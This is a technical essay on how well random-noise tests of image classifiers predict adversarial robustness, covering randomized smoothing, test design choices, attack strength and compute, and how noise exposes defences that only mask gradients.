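A model can have errors close to an image and still make almost none in noise, if the noise rarely reaches the error region. Consider two CIFAR-10 models tested on the same image. Model A has a flat boundary and a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts its nearest error about 0.23 from the image. Model B is right everywhere except inside a ball of radius 1 whose surface is 0.05 from the image. Model B's nearest error is closer, but it classifies nearly all noisy copies correctly because they are about 5.5 from the image, well outside the ball.

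| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise error rate at σ = 0.1 | 1% | Practically zero |
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Model B does better on the noise test, but model A does better against an attack with a budget of 0.1. At the usual budget of 0.5, the attack breaks both models, so adversarial accuracy at that budget alone would show no difference between them.

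Noise can almost always miss even a large pocket. If the ball had a radius of 30, only about one noisy copy in a hundred million would land in it, though the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55.

Paiton and colleagues found strong evidence against tiny isolated pockets of error near ordinary images, although Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples are isolated. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the closest error, then the closest error in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close between those directions too. These results don't rule out a region that is broad in 50 directions but bends away in most of the other 3,022, which noise could still miss.

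In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues measured how often random changes miss an error that an attack has found. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes, each at most a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length.

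| Maximum length of the random changes, relative to the attack | Attackable images that at least one of 2,000 changes fooled |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

A pre-trained ResNet-50 was vulnerable to attack on 94.2% of ImageNet images, but random changes of up to ten times the attack's length fooled it on only 2.5% of those images.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that if a flat boundary is ε away and the random change comes from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

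½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a fixed ratio between δ and ε, this error rate shrinks exponentially as n grows. With 3,072 input values and random changes up to ten times as long as the attack, it is about one in ten million. The networks in the experiment had a much higher error rate, so the attack probably didn't find the nearest error, or some boundaries curved around the images.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. This appears to contradict Ford and colleagues, but the two results describe the same geometry at different noise levels. A noise test adds noise of the same σ to each of the image's n values, so the length of the noise grows with n. Substituting δ = σ√n into the bound makes it approach ½exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the boundary, so the limit doesn't depend on n. At σ = 0.1, the noise is 24 times as long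 as the distance to an error at 0.23, and 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary. Sutton and colleagues only tried noise up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary. Noise five times as long would almost never cross it. A model can therefore make no errors in a noise test because σ was too low.

A noise test can therefore show that a model is weak, but not that it is strong. If a model makes many errors under moderate noise, there are probably errors close to the clean images, unless the decision boundary wraps around those images, as it may in the MNIST model. If the model makes no errors under that noise, the nearest error could still be only 0.05 away. A screen based on noise will thus most often err by passing a weak setting, which does less harm than rejecting a strong one if an attack follows.

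### When noise does give a guarantee

There is a method that turns noise results into a proof of robustness, but it does so by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and build a smoothed one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier gives the base classifier many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any Euclidean change smaller than

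R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof covers every base classifier that gives the top class with probability at least p on noisy copies of the original image. When an attacker shifts the image, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length s, it still gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier that meets the condition does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier.

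For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is 0.58. This is the same formula as for a linear model, with 1 − p as the error rate. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, except for a two-class linear model, where the smoothed and base classifiers are identical.

If an attacker moves the image 0.05 into Model B's pocket, the base classifier gets it wrong, but the smoothed classifier still gets it right because nearly all the noisy copies around the new position land outside the pocket. If 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 all get the right label, the method certifies a radius of about 0.38 with 99.9% confidence. Model A's smoothed version is robust only up to 0.23. The noise test therefore ranks the two smoothed classifiers correctly, even though it ranks the original models wrongly.

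*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a key limitation, since smoothing is no use where the output has to match the base model's, as in physics simulations. Training on noise does not replace adding it when the model is in use. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), Li, Wang and colleagues proved an earlier, looser guarantee and found that training for stability under noise improved it. They did not claim that such training alone makes a model robust to attacks. Their method, like Cohen and colleagues', requires noise at test time.

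The guarantee also takes far more computation than an ordinary noise test. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate p, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one consumer GPU. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months, and they certified a sample of 500. Predicting a label with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds. The guarantee is also only probabilistic. Existing methods wrongly certify fewer than 0.1% of images, but *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even that too many for security-critical uses.

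Smoothing also reduces clean accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise heavily distorted images. These are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each guaranteed Euclidean radius.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% within a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% within a radius of 1, and 19% within 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% within a radius of 3 |

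Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, since a model trained only on clean images cannot be expected to label noisy ones correctly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids this training by passing each noisy copy through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The same guarantee applies to the whole procedure of adding noise, removing it and taking a vote, but the classifier alone is no more robust than before.

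## Setting up the noise test

A noise test takes only a few lines of code, but some of the choices the tester makes in writing them can reverse the ranking of the settings.

### The noise level

The noise level σ matters most. If it is too low, every setting scores close to its clean accuracy, and if it is too high, every setting scores close to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Either way, the remaining differences have little to do with robustness.

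In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models in various ways and measured how often the models' predicted labels stayed the same under random changes to the input. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks share the ResNet-18 architecture and differ only in training. Zhang and colleagues set the size of the noise by a radius, the most that any pixel value may change, so the column headings are not values of σ. The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

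| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 96.2% | 61.9% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 70.5% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% |

At a radius of 0.03, the gap between the best and worst networks is about 3 points, and the two specially trained networks look identical. At 0.12, the gap is 61 points. A developer who tested only at 0.03 would conclude that the training method hardly matters.

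Too much noise is just as bad. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new type of network on noisy images, raises σ up to 1.20. At that level, about two thirds of mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white, and few models could do much better than guessing.

The useful range of σ depends on the data. Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy images and tested them at the same σ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. On ImageNet, where an ordinary network scored 75.9% on clean images, the noise-trained networks still reached 65.2% at σ = 0.4 and 54.0% at 0.8. ImageNet photographs have far more pixels, which probably lets a network average out more of the noise. The useful range also depends on the model. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on the five noise levels of a standard ImageNet benchmark. Accuracy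 dropped visibly only from the third level, and the fifth often hid the object completely, so the paper's experiments leave out the fifth level.

A sensible way to start is to run the ordinary model at six or eight noise levels and keep those where its accuracy is well below its clean accuracy and well above chance. The attack budget is a reason to prefer the higher levels. If the boundary is flat and the nearest error is 0.5 away, errors are far too rare to measure at σ = 0.1 but occur in 2.3% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25.

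### One level or a curve

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the ImageNet benchmark that *SwordBench* used. It tests every kind of distortion at five levels because noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. A network's score for each distortion is its total error over the five levels divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network. For Gaussian noise, the score is 97% for VGG-11, 87% for ResNet-18 and 80% for ResNet-50.

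Adding up results over several noise levels protects the tester from one unlucky choice of σ, but it can hide cases where one setting does better at low noise and another at high noise. The ranking then depends on how many low and high levels the tester included. It is better to keep the levels separate, so that the tester can later rank settings by whichever level agrees best with a few real attacks. Testing at five levels takes five times the computation of testing at one, which is still very little.

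The alternative is to fix the error rate and report the noise. Ford and colleagues did this by finding the noise level σ at which each image's error rate is 1%, recording σ = 0 for images that the model mislabels without noise. Because each image gets its own noise level, none can be stuck near 0% or 100% error, and the linear formula converts that level directly into a distance.

The drawback is computation. With 100 noisy copies per image, a true error rate of 1% produces no errors 37% of the time. With 1,000 copies, the tester can estimate σ to within about 5%, but finding the right noise level by repeatedly halving the search range takes perhaps ten rounds, or 10,000 runs of the model per image. AutoAttack takes about as much computation, so this version of the noise test saves almost none on the same images.

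A version that takes less compute gives one number per network, the noise level at which accuracy on the whole test set falls to a chosen figure. This number separates the three networks above. Straight-line interpolation between points on the accuracy curve puts the noise level at which accuracy falls to 90% at about 0.04 for ordinary training and 0.085 for noise training. The PGD-trained network would reach 90% at about 0.13 if its curve continues on its current trend.

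### Clipping, rounding and saved files

Gaussian noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the tester must decide whether to clip them back into range. The procedure in *ConwayNet* is to scale the image to the range 0 to 1, add the noise, clip, round down to one of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, and then normalise the image by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.

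The test result depends on whether the noise is added before or after normalisation. If the training data have a standard deviation of 0.25, then noise with σ = 0.1 added after normalisation equals noise with σ = 0.025 on the original scale. Noise that small would barely affect accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the tester might conclude that the models are very robust.

Clipping keeps the noisy images within the range a camera could produce, which attacks also respect. Without clipping, the noise is exactly Gaussian, as the linear formula and the smoothing guarantee both require. Clipping has the most effect on very dark and very bright areas. On a black pixel, it resets half of the noise draws to 0, which halves the average squared change and raises the average brightness by 0.4σ. Most of each MNIST image is black, so a clipped test on MNIST has roughly half the noise power of an unclipped test at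 the same σ. Either choice is defensible if the tester uses it for every setting and reports it.

Saving the noisy images to disk is riskier than adding the noise in memory. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and JPEG discards some fine detail, which makes up most of the noise. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, trained on noisy images, at the most severe level of Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory but 10% when they used the released files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

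Average accuracy over all five levels of Gaussian noise dropped far more for one network than for the other, which is worse for a screening test than a uniform drop would be.

| Network | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Inception v3, noise training | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Difference | 27.2 points | 3.7 points |

Compression removed most of the advantage of noise training, and for some other distortions it reversed which network did better. With the mildest fog, the ordinary network was 2 points ahead on images distorted in memory but 1.6 points behind on the saved files. The CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark doesn't have this problem, because Hendrycks and Dietterich released it as uncompressed arrays. It is safest to generate the noise in memory at test time, from a fixed random seed.

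### How many images, how many draws

If a tester makes one noisy copy of each of N images and the model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.46 points with the full 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1.45 points with 1,000. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a model that scores 70% on 1,000 images could have a true accuracy of about 67% or 73%.

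If two settings are tested on different images, the difference between their accuracies has a larger standard error than either accuracy, because both errors contribute. With 1,000 images each, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance. Much of this error comes from some images being harder than others, and testing both settings on the same images removes that part. Only images that one setting gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the difference. Suppose A alone is right on 60 of 1,000 images and B alone on 40. A leads by 2 points, and the standard error is √100/1,000, or 1 point. Getting the same precision from separate images would take about four times as many images per setting.

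Both settings should also add the same noise to each image, so that neither gets an easier draw. The simplest method is to seed the random generator from the image's index in the test set. A single seed at the start of the run is less reliable, because changing the batch size or image order can change the noise each image gets.

Testing more images improves the accuracy estimate much more than adding noise draws per image. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the images right, always gets 20% wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the rest right on any draw. Its noise accuracy is 70%. With 1,000 images, going from one draw per image to 100 reduces the standard error only from 1.45 to 1.27 points, because 80% of the images give the same result on every draw. Using one draw on each of 10,000 images takes a tenth of the computation and reduces the standard error to 0.46 points.

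Repeated noise draws are useful when the tester wants an error rate for each image. Zhang and colleagues used 100 draws per image, but that can still miss many images that the model sometimes gets wrong. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. For an image with an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, 100 draws would show no errors about nine times out of ten.

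The noise and the training have separate random seeds. Ford and colleagues repeated the test with new noise ten times per point on their accuracy curves, which shows only how much the score varies with the noise draw. Retraining with a new seed shows how much a setting's score depends on luck in training, which matters more for ranking settings. With 10,000 images, one noise seed is usually enough, and the remaining computation is better used to train a second or third model.

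### Which images to count

Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, and they corrected earlier code that had included misclassified images. When they test attacks, they use all the test images, as most researchers do.

The results change if the noise test also counts every image. Multiplying the figures in the first table by clean accuracy gives a close estimate of the new results, leaving out only the few images that noise happens to correct.

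| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91% | 59% | 42% | 29% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| On PGD attacks | 83% | 81% | 79% | 77% |

The PGD-trained network is the most robust of the three to attacks, but here it ranks last at the smallest radius, second at 0.08 and first from 0.10 upwards. Testing all the images at a low noise level mostly measures clean accuracy and would lead a developer to reject the best setting.

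Counting only the correct images avoids this, but it tests each model on a different set of images, which loses some of the benefit of pairing. It also makes a model that gets only the easy images right look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich had a similar problem when comparing networks with different accuracies. ResNet-50 had much lower total error under distortion than AlexNet, but the improvement disappeared when they subtracted each network's clean error.

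Adversarial accuracy counts every image, so I expect noise accuracy over all images to be a more natural predictor of it than noise accuracy over only the images the model classifies correctly without noise, provided σ is high enough. The tester can compute either figure later if a file records, for each image, whether the model was right without noise and how many noisy copies it got right.

### Counting the worst of many draws

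An attack needs only one error per image, so a tester can bring the noise test closer to an attack by failing an image if any of several noisy copies fools the model. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 2,048 random changes per image, and then with 700,000, which gives an even chance of finding an error that occurs once in a million draws. Even 700,000 draws fooled the network on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation budgets.

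This is partly because Rossolini made the noise the same size as the attack. As the paper describes it, the method draws Gaussian noise and rescales it to the attack budget ε. In the max norm, this means the largest of about 150,000 values must equal ε, and that value is typically about 4.6 times the standard deviation σ. At ε = 8/255, σ is therefore about 0.007, less than a tenth of that of the mildest noise in ImageNet-C.

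Drawing more noise samples is also an inefficient way to find distant errors. If the boundary is flat, a search has an even chance of finding an error at these distances.

| Draws per image | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2,048 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 700,000 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 700,000 less than doubles the distance. Doubling σ doubles it with no extra computation, though too much noise ruins the image. Using 700,000 draws takes about a hundred times as many model runs as AutoAttack, so it is useful for research but not for screening. Ten or twenty draws at a well-chosen σ are practical and may help when most images have low error rates.

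### Biasing the noise towards an attack

Rossolini's other method starts from an attack and asks how much of its success survives when most of the change is random. Let v be the direction of the attack's change to the image, scaled to length 1. The tester draws standard Gaussian noise, adds κ times v to it, and rescales the result to the same size r as the attack. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the model gets the resulting image wrong:

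R(x; v, κ, r) = P[the model mislabels x + Π(ξ)], where ξ ~ N(κv, I)

and Π is the rescaling to size r. At κ = 0 this is an ordinary noise test with noise of the attack's size. As κ grows, the noise closes in on the attack itself.

For an image with D input values, the random part has length of about √D, so it dominates when κ is much smaller than √D, and the attack dominates when κ is well above it. Rossolini proposes D^(1/4) as an intermediate reference value and presents it as convenient, not optimal. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has D = 150,528, which gives √D ≈ 388 and D^(1/4) ≈ 19.7. For a Euclidean attack of length 1, this noise moves the image only about 0.05 in the attack's direction, but that is still about 20 times as far as plain noise typically moves it. For CIFAR-10, the reference value is about 7.4 and the noise moves the image 13% of the attack's length, so risks on the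 two datasets are not comparable.

The main experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and 256 draws per image. The results are for a ResNet-50 with a max-norm budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference κ | κ needed for an average risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 0.079 | 54 |
| PGN | 100% | 0.061 | 67 |
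| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 |

MI-FGSM takes several small FGSM steps with momentum, and PGN adds noise and a penalty on sharp curvature. Rossolini's own directional noisy attack averages the gradients from ten noisy copies of the image at each of its ten steps to look for a broad region of errors. Even so, an attack that succeeds on 99% of images has a risk of only about 0.11. Noise is least likely to produce the errors that strong attacks exploit. For PGD with 20 steps, the strongest attack in the table, 98.5% of the biased noise does no harm.

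Rossolini wanted to know whether attack results help predict the effects of random noise, but the findings are also relevant to the opposite question. These results are for the four ImageNet models at the same budget.

| Model | PGD success, 20 steps | FGSM success | Risk along FGSM's direction | Risk along the directional noisy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.130 | 0.148 |
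| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.9% | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% | 87.1% | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| ViT-B | 99.7% | 64.5% | 0.045 | 0.045 |

PGD breaks all four models almost completely, so its success rate can't rank them. The risk ranks them in the same order as the success rates of five of the six attacks, including FGSM. The exception is 5-step PGD, which swaps the last two models. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 had a lower risk than a ResNet-32, and every attack at this budget succeeded less often against the VGG-16.

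This is encouraging for a screen that uses little compute. The tester needs one gradient per image to find FGSM's direction, then only a few biased draws. But the evidence comes from six models with ordinary training, and Rossolini didn't test the method as a way of choosing between settings. The method also shares a weakness of gradient attacks, since masked gradients would give a useless direction and reduce the test to plain noise.

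Rossolini also found that the images most at risk under weakly biased noise were mostly those on which the model already had low confidence. For ViT-B, no image with a confidence above 0.8 had a risk as high as 0.5, even at κ = 20. So much of what a noise test measures may be the model's confidence on clean images, which a developer can get without running the test.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

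The tester can also keep plain noise and summarise the results differently. *PRBench* includes a measure from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), the share of images on which a model withstands all but a small fraction ρ of the noise. With 100 draws and ρ = 0.01, an image passes if at most one draw fools the model. This stricter count can show differences between models more clearly when the noise level is too low. Under uniform noise with a radius of 0.03, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 97.6% of its labels on average and the PGD-trained one 99.6%, a gap of 2 points. By the stricter count they scored 89.8% and 98.0%, a gap of 8 points. The only extra computation is the repeated draws.

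*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) changes the noise instead, and replaces a fixed distribution such as the Gaussian with a pessimistic one that it learns.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a whole scale of measures. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a randomly changed image. Their measure is

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

which is the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the largest possible loss as q grows. Suppose 99 of 100 random changes give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 5. The measure is 0.15 at q = 1, 3.2 at q = 10 and 4.8 at q = 100.

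Rice and colleagues computed it for three CIFAR-10 networks, with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Lower is better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| On random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The PGD-trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1 and the best by q = 100. It is also the best under attack, so a measure with a high q would have ranked these networks correctly where the average loss did not.

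Plain random draws can't measure the total accurately at high q, because nearly all of it comes from rare changes with a very high loss, which a random sample usually misses. With 500 plain draws, the estimates at q = 1,000 were 0.76 for both the noise-trained and the PGD-trained network, which hid the difference between them. Rice and colleagues instead used a sampling method that follows the gradient towards changes with a higher loss. It took 500 gradient steps per image, as many as the PGD attack in the same comparison, so a developer who has enough compute for this estimate also has enough to run the attack.

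## Choosing the attacks the noise test must predict

A noise test that agrees with an attack is only as informative as the attack. If the attack misses most of the errors within its budget, weak models will have high measured adversarial accuracy, and a noise test that ranks the models the same way will reproduce the attack's mistakes.

### Why a weak attack proves little

FGSM takes the least compute of the gradient attacks and is the least informative. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) point out that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it to show how linearly networks behave, and that many defences resist it almost perfectly. For example, training on a weak attack can leave a network with gradients that point in a useless direction near each image. FGSM then fails even though misclassified inputs are as close to the image as before.

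Taking more steps makes an attack stronger, but not always strong enough. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack and each of its parts on 25 CIFAR-10 models from published defence papers, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. One part is 100 steps of APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The table shows the five models that did best against that part alone, with Mądry and colleagues' model for comparison.

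| Rank under APGD | Accuracy under APGD | Rank under AutoAttack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 25 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 17 | 36.5% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 22 | 26.9% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 16 | 36.6% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 1 | 59.5% |
| 19 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 10 | 44.0% |

The model that ranked first under APGD was last under AutoAttack. A noise test that agreed perfectly with APGD here would have ranked four poor models above the best one.

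### How much compute each attack takes

A gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes. Each gradient step therefore takes about three times as much compute as testing one noisy copy. The table applies this ratio to the settings used by Jung and colleagues and by Croce and Hein.

| Test | Work per image | Compute, in forward passes |
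|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 1 noisy copy | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 gradient step | 3 |
| PGD | 40 gradient steps | 120 |
| APGD | 100 gradient steps | 300 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | about 10,700 |

A tester can stop attacking an image once any attack breaks it, so only the images that survive every attack need the full 10,700 passes. On Mądry and colleagues' model, the average is at most about 4,900 passes per image. On an ordinary model, the first 100 steps break nearly every image, so the average is at most 300.

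Weak settings take little compute to attack, so rejecting them with a noise test saves less than it seems to. If six of thirty settings are as robust as Mądry and colleagues' model and the other 24 have no robustness, rejecting those 24 saves only about a fifth of the compute. The saving is larger when all the settings use adversarial training, because even the poor ones survive the first attack on many images and need further attacks on those.

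A better single attack can also reduce compute. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start APGD on the cross-entropy loss, then switch to a loss based on the gaps between class scores. They measured accuracy and running time on a robust CIFAR-10 network, using one data-centre GPU and 100 steps per run.

| Attack | Accuracy | Time |
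|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 70.3% | 272 seconds |
| APGD with the switch, best version | 67.4% | 275 seconds |
| APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 67.3% | 1,938 seconds |

The improved attack comes within 0.2 points of the strongest one and takes a seventh of the time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest using it inside AutoAttack. At the same processing speed, testing one noisy copy of every test image should take about a second. For a developer comparing many settings, the improved attack looks like a much better check on the noise test than FGSM, though its accuracy figures are still slightly too high.

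An attack can also fail because it stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds on more images. They estimate that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, and that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, so it can miss a weakness specific to one defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to build an attack for a particular defence and builds attacks for thirteen defences. The attacker looks for possible weak points in the defence's paper and code, writes a loss suited to gradient descent, chooses a method to minimise it, and repeats the process using what they learn from each attempt.

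This mostly takes researchers' time. Carlini and colleagues mention a study whose researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A developer whose thirty settings all use the same defence can probably adapt one attack and run it on all of them.

### How masked gradients make a weak model look strong

At each step, PGD moves each pixel in a direction set by the gradient. If the gradient is zero, random or wrong, the steps don't help find an error. The image keeps its correct label, so the tester counts it as robust, even though the nearest error is as close as it was before.

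This can happen just because a model is very confident. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the probability of the right class approaches 1, and eventually rounds to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the model's labels. Croce and Hein found a published defence whose gradients were almost all zero. Cross-entropy APGD reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while AutoAttack, which also uses a loss that scaling doesn't affect, reduced it to 40.2%.

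Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences designed in ways that mask gradients. They describe three causes:

- The defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding.
- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next.
- The computation is so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

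Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

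There had been a warning in the original results. Examples transferred from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full access should always do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues list this and four other signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box one.
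- Accuracy does not fall to zero when the attack has an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not break more images.

The unlimited-budget check is easy to apply under the max norm. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model still scores 40% at that budget, the attack is faulty.

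Rossolini found that random changes within the attack budget cause far fewer errors than attacks do, so a random search that finds no errors is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

A model can also mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights every time it runs. At a budget of 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and the version with noisy weights kept 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel the randomness, the noisy version fell to 44.5%, below the network without the noise.

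They recommend including an attack that averages gradients whenever a model makes random choices. Their attack used 10 steps and 5 restarts, so averaging raises the compute from 150 to 3,750 forward passes per image.

### What noise reveals about broken defences

Masking cannot fool a noise test, because the test uses no gradients. Ford and colleagues checked whether a noise test would have exposed ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. The defences were:

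- JPEG compression
- bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixels to fewer brightness levels
- pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly
- a trained denoiser
- random resizing and padding

Ford and colleagues tested each defence in Gaussian noise, with ten trials per point. None of them improved accuracy.

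The strongest defences in the paper that proposed total variance minimisation had kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero. For JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, they computed gradients as if the transformation had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. Accuracy with random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to zero when they optimised the attack over many random choices.

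The noise results make sense if the decision boundaries are roughly flat. A defence that really moves the nearest errors further away should then do much better in noise. If a setting gains thirty points under PGD but none in noise, the developer should run a black-box attack before believing the gain.

This is good evidence that the noise test can detect false robustness, but weaker evidence that it can identify real robustness. Every ImageNet defence in the check was ineffective, so the check could not show how often the test would reject a sound one. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did perform better in noise, but Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which resists small max-norm changes, did not.

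Passing the check does not prove robustness either, because a defence could mask its gradients and also make the model less sensitive to noise. The noisy-weight defence may be an example, since it trains the network to work despite random disturbances. Popovic and colleagues did not test it on noisy images, however. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing general-purpose defences with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, but only if the developer has not trained on that noise.

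### Matching the attack to the intended use

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A spam filter that outsiders try to fool needs different tests from a self-driving car that might have a rare accident. The car has no attacker, but an attack is still useful for finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

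The attack budget should reflect changes that the system might face and that leave the correct label unchanged. Which of two settings is more robust can change as the budget grows, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. A developer can then see whether the noise score tracks accuracy at the realistic budget or only at much larger ones.

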